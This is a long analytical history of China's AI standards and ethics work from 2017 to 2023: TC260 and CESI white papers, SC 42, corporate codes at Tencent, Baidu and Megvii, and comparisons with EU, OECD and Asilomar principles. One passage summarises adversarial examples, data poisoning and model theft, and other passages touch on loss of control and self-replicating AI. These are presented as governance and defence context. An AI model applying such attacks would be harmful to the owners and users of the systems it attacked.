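TC260's working group on big data security wrote a longer, more technical white paper dated October 2019. TC260 officially released it that December, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The 29 contributing organizations included Baidu, Huawei, several cybersecurity firms, IBM's Chinese arm and two local government bodies, but again no civil society group.

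TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* treated AI security as part of cybersecurity. It defined AI security as the measures that protect AI systems from attack, illegal use and accidents and keep them stable and reliable. Because the definition includes accidents, it covers both senses of *anquan*, safety and security, but its viewpoint is that of an engineer defending a network. The table lists the main risks in the paper beside the standards it proposed.

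| Area | Risks | Proposed standards |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and models | Attacks on models, hidden bias, decisions nobody can explain | Trustworthiness of machine-learning models |
| Data | Excessive collection, leaks by contractors who label data, users who cannot withdraw data after training | Security of datasets and of data labelling |
| Infrastructure | Flaws in open-source software, unpredictable behaviour in systems that keep learning after release | Security of open-source frameworks |
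| Products | Attacks on driverless cars, smart speakers and biometric systems | A general guide, then standards for products such as door locks and speakers |
| Abuse | Voice-cloning fraud, automated cyberattacks, fake faces and handwriting | Detection techniques, for example for swapped faces |

The paper described three attacks on models. In an adversarial example attack, someone changes an input so slightly that people barely notice, and the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers had altered a stop sign this way so that a detection system mistook it for a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data, which works best against systems that retrain often, such as spam filters. In model theft, the attacker sends many queries to someone else's model and trains a copy on the answers.

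The papers also covered wider effects, including autonomous weapons, the manipulation of public opinion and the loss of low- and medium-skilled jobs. They discussed whether the law should give AI systems certain rights, which is one of two possible meanings of the 2017 plan's clause on legal standing.

The paper barely discusses loss of control. It notes that deep-learning systems show "emergence" and "autonomy", but treats these mainly as reasons why people cannot explain the systems' decisions. It uses "controllability" to mean the ability to prevent people from abusing AI, deliberately or not. It summarises the Asilomar principles, a list from a 2017 conference in California that includes human control, but does not propose a standard for human control. The risk chapter leaves out CESI's concerns about design goals and about officials who misuse data. The paper's example of unlawful face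 recognition comes from a school in Sweden.

The gap analysis found that China had no official security standard for AI itself. TC260 had standards for fingerprint and iris recognition and for personal data, and was working on others for smart homes and vehicles. The drafters recommended seven priority standards and wanted committees to start with mature products, urgent needs and problems that incidents had exposed. They also proposed an early-warning mechanism, which the 2017 plan had called for. Officials would first compile a catalogue of highly dangerous AI technologies and products, then write a warning plan and standards for managing the risks.

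Progress on the priorities was slow. In August 2024 Zhu still listed a security specification for training data as a draft, and by then the draft was about generative AI. TC260 had published its first security requirements for generative AI services only that year.

### The 2020 guidelines and the 2021 white paper

TC260's scheme quickly reached national policy. In July 2020 the Standardization Administration of China, the CAC, the NDRC, MOST and MIIT jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*. The five bodies wanted preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and an initial system of standards with a testing platform by 2023. They sorted AI standards into eight groups, one of which, "security and ethics", was to run through all the others. The six headings under security are those TC260 had proposed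 nine months earlier, and smart door locks are again among the priorities.

Ethics got much less space, with a short paragraph on AI's effect on traditional morality and the legal order. The agencies named health care, transport and emergency rescue as the main areas for ethics standards. They did not name policing or the courts, although they planned technical standards for both, including video analysis and biometric recognition for public security.

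CESI published its next white paper, the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, in July 2021. Its more than 50 contributors included IBM, Microsoft and the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The paper added an analysis of the AI supply chain, a model of an AI system's life cycle and a list of standards based on the 2020 guidelines. Its table of contents, unlike that of the 2018 edition, has no section on safety, ethics and privacy.

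A division of labour is a likelier explanation than a loss of interest at CESI. TC260 had taken over security, and the Governance Expert Committee had published its ethics principles in 2019. Standards specialists also kept working on ethics elsewhere. A national working group on AI standards repeated CESI's two principles in a 2019 report on ethical risk. Years later, SESEC's *Plenary Meeting of SACTC28SC42 for AI* (2025) reported that China's national AI standards subcommittee was supporting MOST on ethical guidelines for AI research. The drawback of this arrangement was that a company reading the main white paper on AI standards no longer came across the criticism of its own engineers. The subcommittee's focus has since moved further towards industry. According to SESEC's *SACSC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026), both priorities it added at its second Standards Week in 2025 concerned applications.

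### China joins the international committee

The international counterpart of this work is SC 42, the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, created in October 2017. According to DigiChina, several people familiar with the process described a hard contest over who would run the secretariat, which guides a committee's work. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) won the secretariat. China got to host the first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became chair.

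CESI's vice-president, Sun Wenlong, led a large delegation of companies and universities to the Beijing meeting and presented the new white paper. The Chinese side wanted three things in particular:

- *Posts.* Liu Yuli of CESI became convener of a study group on computational approaches to AI. Chinese media presented this as a gain in China's "right to speak", meaning its influence over international rules.
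- *Technical content.* Chinese representatives submitted proposals on how to represent and compress neural networks and on knowledge maps.
- *A say on ethics.* An official Chinese account of the meeting described standards as a way to lead international governance of AI safety and ethics. JTC 1 indicated that it would push for SC 42 to cover social questions such as algorithmic bias.

Chinese influence also came through companies. Later in 2018 the IEC published the white paper *Artificial intelligence across industries*, with major contributions from the appliance maker Haier. CESI and Huawei were on the project team, alongside German and South Korean organisations.

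### Would civil society lose its voice?

Ding, Triolo and Sacks warned that civil society might lose influence because SC 42 had a broad remit and China played a strong role in it. None of the organisations behind CESI's white paper resembled the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profits, or the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

Their description of the Chinese side is accurate except on one point. Zhu found that companies and research institutes drafted the national AI standards, rather than officials, and called the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". But the system had no place for independent critics, and TC260's 2019 contributors fit the same pattern.

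Their fear about SC 42 itself looks exaggerated so far. By October 2019 the committee had five working groups, and China convened only the one on computational approaches. Ireland convened the group on trustworthiness, which handled bias, robustness and ethics. The American standards agency NIST had proposed that group's project on bias, and France had proposed its project on testing the robustness of neural networks.

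Civil society groups also joined SC 42 as liaisons, which are outside organisations with access to a committee's work. In April 2019, *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon 2019) urged the Partnership on AI to consider becoming one. By December 2020 ISO listed the Partnership as a liaison, along with Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. All three were still listed in 2026, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had joined at working-group level.

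Liaisons to SC 42 can comment and send experts, but only national bodies can vote, and ISO keeps the committee's working documents behind a login. No Chinese civil society group is on the liaison list, so a Chinese critic of face recognition would have to go through the Chinese delegation, which CESI coordinated in 2018. SC 42 is closer to a multi-stakeholder process than TC260 is, but it is still mainly a body of national delegations.

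SC 42's publications also show little sign of Chinese dominance. It had published six standards by December 2020 and had 22 in development, and by 2026 ISO listed 59 of its standards as contributing to the UN's development goals. Its best-known standards cover how organisations should manage AI and its risks. China may still have influenced particular clauses, which is hard to see from outside.

People who worry mainly about advanced AI make a different criticism. Cihon found that ISO's work aimed chiefly at market efficiency and that leading AI labs concerned about safety were "conspicuously absent" from standards bodies. Cihon also doubted that market pressure alone would make labs adopt standards for fundamental research, because customers never see that work. The Chinese and international committees shared this weakness, as both wrote mostly about products and neither had a standard for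 keeping a highly capable AI system under human control.

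## 2017 to 2021: How leading firms took up AI ethics

Several companies that worked on the standards white papers also published their own ethics texts. Arcesati (2021), in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study for the German think tank MERICS, cites a CAICT white paper that named companies as the main governors of AI in the near term. Binding rules on algorithms were still years away, so for a while the firms' own promises were a large part of China's AI regulation. It therefore matters whether anyone outside the firms could check them.

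### The Tencent and CAICT book

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, moved early. In November 2017 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a book on national AI strategy with CAICT and two other Tencent units. Parts of the book, titled *Artificial Intelligence* in its English edition, are sales material, including a claim that developers can "gain huge traffic and revenue" from Tencent's open platform.

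*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) translates passages from the ethics chapter that discuss the Asilomar principles in detail and call for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The second phrase probably refers to the novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk recites a spell to tighten a band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves. The Asilomar principles cover catastrophic risks and AI systems that improve themselves, so a leading company and a ministry's think tank were discussing these subjects in print four months after the 2017 plan came out.

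They also had a strategic motive. In another chapter they urged China to take the lead in writing AI ethics guidelines, and to go "from being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation, training and the handling of AI's problems. CESI expressed a similar ambition two months later when it referred to the "commanding heights" of standards. The worry about AI may still be sincere, but wanting prestige gives people a reason to publish principles whether or not anyone carries them out.

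CAICT launched the book at a seminar that included representatives of the Supreme People's Court, and the guests disagreed. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, thought that AI was an unstoppable trend that people should embrace without worrying too much. Li Guobin, head of a research institute on communication law, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they arose.

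Few people at Chinese institutions had direct contact with the Western debate that the book drew on. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the only one Ding counted among the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference. Three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. But Chinese researchers were helping to translate *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE.

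### Whether to build strong AI

In 2018 Chinese researchers were also discussing whether anyone should try to build strong AI, a machine with general intelligence like a person's. Zhou Zhihua, who runs a well-known machine-learning lab at Nanjing University, took the firmest position. He argued in an article for the China Computer Federation, the national society for computing, that AI researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible (Ding 2019, *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*).

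Zhou was not condemning all AI research. In an interview with Nanjing University, Zhou divided the field into two areas and described strong AI as the one people know from science-fiction films. If strong AI is a separate project, researchers can give it up with little effect on medical imaging, translation or driverless cars. Treating it as separate was reasonable in 2018, when engineers mostly built a new model for each task. That view is much harder to defend now that companies sell one general-purpose model for almost everything, because improving the product also makes it more general.

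Another weakness of Zhou's position is that it works only if nearly everyone keeps to it. A lab that abstains does not stop its competitors, and the State Council had just told China's AI researchers to lead the world by 2030.

Others accepted the research but wanted it supervised. On 18 September 2018, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a group of industry experts and academicians announced the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development. According to *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018), the initiative called for risk assessment and oversight when machines improve or replicate themselves. This wording is close to one of the Asilomar principles, and the initiative came six years before TC260 advised companies to watch for self-replication. It was a conference pledge and did not bind any company.

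Opinions varied widely around these two positions. Zhao Tingyang, whose essay ChinAI translated, thought that people should take superintelligence seriously. According to Ding's 2018 report, other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed calls for regulation and had no patience for philosophising. Tencent staff saw general AI as a goal and listed "multi-tasks and AGI" under "next step" in slides on the website of the LF AI Foundation, an open-source software group. The question stayed open for years, and *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey in China on whether strong AI is possible and whether anyone should build it.

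### Principles at Tencent and Baidu

In late 2018, according to a World Economic Forum article (2019), Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si Xiao, the head of Tencent Research Institute, developed these principles in more detail and abbreviated them in English as ARCC, pronounced "ark". The institute writes on its page about the framework that AI needs an "ethical ark" as humanity once needed Noah's.

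Arcesati considered Tencent's principles the most detailed that any Chinese company had issued by 2021, with specific attention to the transparency of algorithms. But the commitments vary in how much they bear on safety. Under "available", Tencent says that AI should reach as many people as possible, narrow the technology gap and respect human dignity, rights and cultural diversity, much of which a company can do by selling more AI. "Controllable" has more to do with safety, but it is too general to help an engineer decide when to hold back a product.

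Tencent's approach to AI ethics was also hard to check from outside. In January 2019, after the principles came out, the investment manager Federated Hermes met Tencent and urged it to explain that approach in its next report on environmental, social and governance matters. Tencent now promises to keep refining a framework for managing AI risks.

In one case from this period, Tencent acted against a risky AI product. In August 2019 the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over privacy and copyright. Regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action, and Tencent restricted some access to the app on WeChat, citing security risks. Arcesati presents this as an example of public pressure, which seems right, since users complained first.

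Baidu has a shorter list of four principles, which its chief executive, Robin Li, put forward in May 2018 and the company repeated in its 2020 sustainability report. According to Federated Hermes, the highest principle is safety and controllability, followed by more equal access to technology, AI that helps people learn and grow, and AI that brings people more freedom. Ranking safety first improves on an unranked list because it makes clear, at least on paper, that safety should take priority when the principles conflict.

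Baidu's reputation may have influenced the timing. On 26 March 2018 Li had told a business forum in Beijing that Chinese consumers favour efficiency at the expense of privacy, as Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) reported, and social media users fiercely attacked the remark.

Baidu's most concrete safety work was on driverless cars. In July 2018 it published a safety report on its Apollo driving platform, with recommended practices for putting such systems into production. It later joined ten other international companies in a white paper on applying the car industry's existing safety standards to automated driving, and one of its labs studied adversarial attacks on driving models. Other engineers can check this kind of work for faults, which they cannot do with a principle such as "equality".

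Li did not think companies could settle AI ethics by themselves. In March 2019, speaking as a national political adviser, he asked for government-led research and "top-level design" on the subject, according to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). Meanwhile, CAICT, a state think tank, was giving companies the main role.

### Baidu joins and leaves the Partnership on AI

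Baidu also joined the international Partnership on AI, which announced it as its first Chinese member on 16 October 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018). Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, said the company joined because the effects of AI cross borders, so it wanted to share its views with foreign colleagues and learn from them, and because companies should think about safety, fairness and transparency at the start of every project. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, said that a conversation about the future of AI was incomplete without China. The Partnership planned to recruit more Chinese members and to bring companies and civil society groups together.

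Membership did not commit Baidu to much. Members agreed to try to uphold a set of shared tenets, and Baidu's specialists were to join the working groups, one of which dealt with safety-critical AI. Reuters' *Baidu- The first Chinese firm to join U.S. artificial intelligence ethics group* (2018) noted that the company was joining a group led by big American firms during a political dispute over AI.

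Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, reported statements from both sides. Baidu said that it shared the Partnership's vision, was discussing renewing its membership and remained open to other ways of working with the industry. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Neither side mentioned politics in these statements.

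*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a short newsletter article, reports that outside experts saw tension between the United States and China as a bigger reason for Baidu's departure than the cost of membership. It also reports an estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars to be members. A $300,000 fee would have been about 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, which Baidu could easily afford. Baidu left while Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

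Cost could still explain why Baidu's membership lapsed. Companies often cut small budgets that nobody defends in a bad year, and the statement about renewal suggests that Baidu wanted to keep the option of rejoining. Federated Hermes records that Baidu reaffirmed its active participation in the Partnership in 2020, perhaps before the membership lapsed. Politics probably made the fee harder to justify inside the company, but there is no direct evidence for this.

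The departure left the Partnership without a Chinese member. Its members included Human Rights Watch, and Chinese companies had few other forums where they met such critics as fellow members.

### The industry alliance's draft pledge

The companies had a much larger forum at home, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT led the group that set it up in October 2017, and DigiChina called the alliance "pseudo-official". By mid-2019 it had more than 250 ordinary members and more than 125 council members. Its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. On 31 May 2019 the alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and gave its members and the public a month to comment.

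The draft has 18 articles, some of them quite specific. Signatories would:

- make sure that people can supervise an AI system and take it over promptly, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control";
- be able to explain, trace and verify a system's decisions;
- keep testing algorithms so that they do not discriminate by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief;
- carry out ethical reviews and help retrain workers whose jobs AI has replaced.

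The article on human takeover is the most interesting for AI safety because it deals with control of a running system, which TC260's 2019 white paper hardly covered. In context, "takeover" probably means something like an emergency stop for a machine or vehicle, since nobody at the time had a system that might resist human control.

Because principles are hard to verify, the China AI Industry Alliance's draft pledge called for making security, transparency and fairness more measurable and for building the means to assess them. Signatories were to "accept society's supervision". But the pledge set no deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties, and it left its interpretation to the alliance. DigiChina found it unclear whether all the members would sign a final version. Five years later the alliance got named companies to sign its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

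The clause on discrimination was already awkward for some members. Alibaba, one of the vice-chairs, developed facial recognition software that could pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-west China. Alibaba said it had used the feature only in testing.

### Megvii, SenseTime and the police

Facial recognition companies had the most need to explain themselves. The start-up Megvii, which makes Face++, published ethics rules on 8 July 2019. Shang (2019), in *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker*, saw a commercial advantage in publishing them, because rules that everyone accepts favour established companies and push others out of the market.

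On paper, Megvii went further than Tencent or Baidu. It had six principles, a code of conduct for staff, a protocol on correct use for customers, and an ethics committee of executives and outside experts, all of which it described to investors when it applied to list in Hong Kong that August. Dai reported in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* that the committee would brief the board on its decisions. According to Quartz's *Chinese AI startup Megvii files for Hong Kong listing amid protests*, customers had to promise not to use the technology for illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringing human rights.

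A promise in a share prospectus is easier to hold a company to than one in a speech, because investors can complain about false statements. But outsiders could not see the committee's work. Arcesati reports that the committee was supposed to act on internal investigations and whistleblowers' complaints, yet one foreign expert listed as a member said he had never joined. The customers' promise was also weak because only Megvii could enforce it, and the company argued that same summer that it could not prevent third parties from misusing its technology.

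By then, as Arcesati recounts, reporters had tied Megvii to the surveillance of Uyghurs. In 2017 Megvii became a technical support unit for a police video laboratory in Xinjiang, where the authorities held at least a million Muslims in camps. In April 2019 the *New York Times* named Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu among the companies behind software for recognising ethnic minorities. In May, Human Rights Watch reported finding Face++ code in a police app used for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, though it later clarified that Megvii did not seem to have actively helped develop the app.

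That October the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, so American firms needed official approval to sell to them. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019) lists 20 government bodies, nearly all of them police bureaus in Xinjiang, and eight companies. The companies included Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision, Dahua and iFlytek. iFlytek had a seat on the Strategic Advisory Committee, and according to Arcesati, its speech recognition helped the police monitor communications in minority languages. The department said it listed the organisations because they were "implicated in human rights violations and abuses", as quoted in Biometric Update's *U.S. drops Entity List hammer on Chinese facial recognition unicorns*.

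The companies protested. The two that had made most of their ethics answered as follows:

- *Megvii* objected strongly and said that the decision reflected "a misunderstanding of our company". It put its revenue from projects in Xinjiang at 1% of the total in 2018 and at nothing in the first half of 2019, according to Xiao and Zhu (2019).
- *SenseTime* was "deeply disappointed" and said that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and had been "actively developing" a code of ethics. It also denied having any business in Xinjiang or knowing of any use of its technology there, according to CNBC's *China's surveillance firms defend themselves after U.S. blacklisting*.

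These replies address only part of the accusation. Megvii's figures confirm that it had worked in Xinjiang but do not cover its sales to police elsewhere. Arcesati found that video surveillance projects in several parts of China required suppliers to detect Uyghurs, so a company could take part in ethnic profiling without earning any revenue in Xinjiang. SenseTime's denial is broader, but it is in the present tense and covers only what the company knew.

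SenseTime did finish its ethics code, and it also set up an ethics committee and adopted three principles, on sustainability, putting people first and controllable technology. SenseTime's *AI ethics* points out that a United Nations guide to AI strategies includes the code. That shows the code got attention abroad, but the guide does not test whether the company follows it.

Megvii's case is the better test because it had rules and a committee in place by mid-2019. It added a research institute on AI governance in January 2020, and its chief executive spoke on ethics at the World AI Conference that July. Between December 2020 and January 2021, the surveillance research group IPVM published new evidence that Megvii had developed technology to detect Uyghur faces. The evidence does not show when Megvii did that work, and some of the work may predate the rules. Arcesati could not tell whether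 the committee had changed anything.

The people who wrote the codes may have meant what they said about privacy and fairness for ordinary users, and never thought that the codes applied to the police. Arcesati argues that the Party ranks national security and stability above individual rights, so from its point of view, surveillance of a group it regards as a threat is compatible with protecting everyone else from harmful AI. Many companies did not seem to find police work troubling either, and they had little room to refuse it because the state was their regulator, their patron and often a major customer.

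The companies did not treat ordinary users especially well, though, and people in China criticized them for it. Some scholars believe companies shelve their principles and use ethics for "moral whitewashing", according to a set of Chinese slides on trustworthy AI available from the UN trade body UNCTAD. The slides add that programmers are hard to interest in ethical problems, a complaint similar to one CESI made in 2018. They give the example of facial recognition apps that experts had advised people to get dressed before using, because the apps photographed the user's whole body without notice.

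## 2019 to 2023: Ethics principles in China and in Western multi-stakeholder bodies

While Chinese companies were writing their own ethics codes, governments and research institutes were drafting principles for the whole field. Four sets came out within ten weeks in 2019. The European Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines on 8 April. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies, adopted its principles on 22 May. A Beijing research institute released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May. On 17 June, a committee under MOST issued eight principles, which Arcesati, in a MERICS study, called the most official Chinese statement on AI ethics as of 2021.

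All four lists include fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, so their headings look much alike. The lists differ in who wrote them, who could object, and what the shared terms mean.

### The Governance Expert Committee

MOST's Promotion Office set up the Governance Expert Committee in early 2019, with Xue Lan as chair, to research policy and find areas for international cooperation. DigiChina lists six other members:

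- Li Renhan of Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun of Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, then at the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi of Megvii, the facial recognition company

This group knew more about AI risk than the 2017 committee did. Its members included Huang and Zeng, neither of whom had served on that committee, and Zhou, who later chaired TC260's working group on AI safety. But no consumer group, trade union or other civil society organisation took part. Megvii still had its seat in June, after reports that spring had linked it to the surveillance of Uyghurs.

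The Governance Expert Committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and sought opinions from "many parties", according to the official introduction to its *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Chinese text of the principles. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations for the committee's first meeting. The committee does not appear to have published the suggestions or explained which it adopted.

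The eight principles are:

1. *Harmony and friendliness.* AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and fit human values. People should avoid misusing it, and malicious use should be banned.
2. *Fairness and justice.* Developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. *Inclusiveness and sharing.* AI should help the environment, poorer regions and vulnerable groups, and nobody should monopolise data or platforms.
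4. *Respect for privacy.* People should know how organisations use their data, have a choice about it and be able to withdraw permission.
5. *Safety and controllability.* Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. China should build the capability to assess and control AI safety, which the 2017 plan had promised for 2025.
6. *Shared responsibility.* Developers, users and others should each know their duties, and people should hear about the risks of AI that affects them.
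7. *Open cooperation.* Countries should work towards common rules while respecting one another's principles and practices.
8. *Agile governance.* Regulators should find and fix problems quickly without holding back innovation, and researchers should keep studying the risks of more advanced AI in future.

Two members gave different impressions of how worried the committee was. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) quotes Li Renhan as saying that AI is "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". Zeng Yi told the same reporter that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term effects of their work, so the principles would depend on educating them.

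A year later Xue was fairly positive about the results, saying that more AI companies had released internal policies based on the principles (Dou 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). The best-known codes do not support this very well, because Tencent and Baidu wrote theirs in 2018 and Megvii published its rules only three weeks after the committee's. Xue also complained that companies still collected too much user data and protected it too weakly.

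### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by MOST and the city government, had published its ethics principles first, with Zeng Yi as lead drafter. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent joined the launch, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

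The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has 15 entries, sorted into research and development, use, and governance. Some go further than the state committee did. Zeng's drafters wanted a "cautious attitude" towards promoting AI applications that could have huge effects on employment, and the 2017 plan had nothing like this. They also wanted countries to cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race", and asked for more detailed guidelines for each field.

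The last entry in the Beijing AI Principles, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people in all areas, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. It also calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) considered this a strength and called the OECD's principles "bland", but noted that the Beijing principles also lacked concrete steps.

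Zeng was probably the main reason for this entry. According to BrainCog, he had been on the advisory board of a University of Cambridge project on AGI and its risks since 2018. Three weeks later, the state committee, which included Zeng, used a very similar sentence but replaced AGI and superintelligence with "more advanced AI". That wording is easier for a ministry to issue because it does not commit anyone to the view that AGI is possible, but it also gives officials less to act on.

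Both texts commit to research and planning. The 2017 Asilomar principles are stronger here because they call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves.

### Four Western processes

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI is the closest counterpart to Xue's committee, because officials convened both. The *Call for applications for the selection of members* provided for up to 30 members, but the Commission chose 52 from nearly 500 applicants. The group released a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, which the Commission published online. The Commission also promised to publish the group's agendas, minutes and members' submissions.

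More than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society advised the OECD on its AI principles, and the governments of 42 countries adopted the final text in May 2019. China is not an OECD member, but on 9 June ministers of the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles taken from the OECD's.

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and gave non-profits half the seats on its board. Its members discuss practices and publish reports, but the Partnership has no role in law-making. Baidu was a member for two years. The Asilomar principles came from a single conference in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited the participants, surveyed them on draft principles, and kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported.

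| | Governance Expert Committee | Beijing AI Principles | EU expert group | OECD expert group | Partnership on AI | Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened it | MOST | BAAI | European Commission | OECD | Technology companies | Future of Life Institute |
| Who chose the members | MOST | BAAI, as far as is known | The Commission, from open applications | The OECD and its member governments | The Partnership admits organisations, which send their own staff | The institute, by invitation |
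| Industry, academia, civil society | 2, 5 and 0 | No list of drafters; universities, institutes and firms endorsed the text | 23, 17 and 6 in the final group, plus 4 from public bodies | Over 50 people from all three, governments and unions | About 100 organisations by 2020, over half of them non-profits | Over 150 people, mostly researchers and people from companies |
| Public comment | Online suggestions, apparently unpublished | None known | Over 500 comments, published | No open consultation known | Not a regular step | None before adoption |
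| Room for dissent | No public dissent known | None known | Members criticised the text in the press and kept their seats | Governments had the last word | Members can leave and say why | Up to 10% could disagree with a principle |
| Link to later law | Ethical Norms of 2021, then ethics review rules | None directly | The EU's AI Act of 2024 | The AI Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's closely | None directly | A non-binding resolution of California's legislature in 2018 |

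The numbers for the EU group come from *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) and describe its final 50 members. Journalists counted 26 of the initial 52 members as business representatives because they included the lobby associations in that category.

The processes in the table do not divide neatly into Chinese and Western groups. Asilomar was an invitation-only meeting of researchers and people from companies, with no public consultation, so it was more like the Beijing process than the EU's. The two most important criteria for a multi-stakeholder process are whether stakeholders can choose their own delegates and whether they can object in public. The Partnership comes closest to meeting both. The EU group meets the second but only partly meets the first, since the Commission decided which applicants got in. The two Chinese processes meet neither.

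### The same words with different meanings

In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" (安全可控) had for years been a slogan for equipment that does not make the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The committee used the phrase as a heading for engineering qualities, such as transparency and resistance to interference, but did not specify who should be in control. A face recognition system is controllable in this sense if the police can adjust it or switch it off, even if the people it identifies have no control over it.

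The EU group used the term "human oversight" for several arrangements, from a person approving each decision to a person deciding whether to use the system at all. This is more specific about the operator's job, but the operator's oversight does not necessarily help the people affected by the decisions. The Asilomar participants wrote that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI. None of these texts explained how to control a system that resists control.

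The committee's call for "human-machine harmony" has no real equivalent in the European or OECD texts. Arcesati offers two readings of it. Zeng, who also wrote a set of Harmonious AI Principles, draws the idea from Chinese philosophy and uses it to mean that people and machines should benefit each other. But in light of the 2017 plan's passages on guiding public opinion, it may mean getting society used to more monitoring. The Beijing AI Principles use "harmony" in a third sense, cooperation between countries and disciplines. The word is too vague for an outsider to tell which meaning the committee as a whole intended, and the committee may not have agreed on one.

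DigiChina's translation of the first principle includes "respecting human rights". Arcesati warned that the phrase did not imply support for liberal democratic values. The Chinese text gives more reason for caution than the English, because the committee wrote *quanyi* (权益), "rights and interests", instead of *renquan* (人权), the standard term for human rights. *Quanyi* also appears in the title of China's consumer protection law. The EU group based its guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which courts can enforce against governments.

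China has accepted stronger language abroad. The G20 principles of June 2019 include respect for "human rights and democratic values", copied from the OECD. The committee used *renquan* (human rights) in its Ethical Norms of 2021, though the same sentence also calls for compliance with "national or regional ethics". Chinese officials can therefore use these terms, and their absence from the 2019 text matters less than the lack of any court or independent body that could hear a complaint that the state had violated human rights.

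**Explainability.** The Chinese principles set a direction for engineers, under which AI systems should "continuously improve" their explainability and "gradually" become open to audits and supervision. The EU group instead wrote that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system significantly affects their lives. The Chinese wording may have been more realistic, since nobody could explain the decisions of large neural networks well. In *No red lines*, a report on the EU group, Klöver and Fanta also found it unclear how developers would meet the European demand while researchers were still looking for a method.

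### Did industry capture the Western bodies?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the EU group, thought that industry had largely won. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they had a list that included:

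- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens
- automatic identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that hide what they are

Industry representatives then pressed for the removal of the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" is in the final version, which refers instead to "tensions" between principles that people should weigh against one another. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, as the main force behind the change; Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, through an employee, through Digitaleurope, and through the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. In slides for a European Parliament hearing, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

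Industry was not behind every deletion, though. Metzinger had also helped write a section on long-term risks, including AI that becomes independent of people. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in, and the final text has only a footnote stating that many members considered such risks unrealistic. EUobserver later reported that Floridi and many other experts advising the EU had extensive funding ties to big technology companies. Those ties are a fair reason to examine their advice, but in 2019 many academics without such funding also considered superintelligence a distraction.

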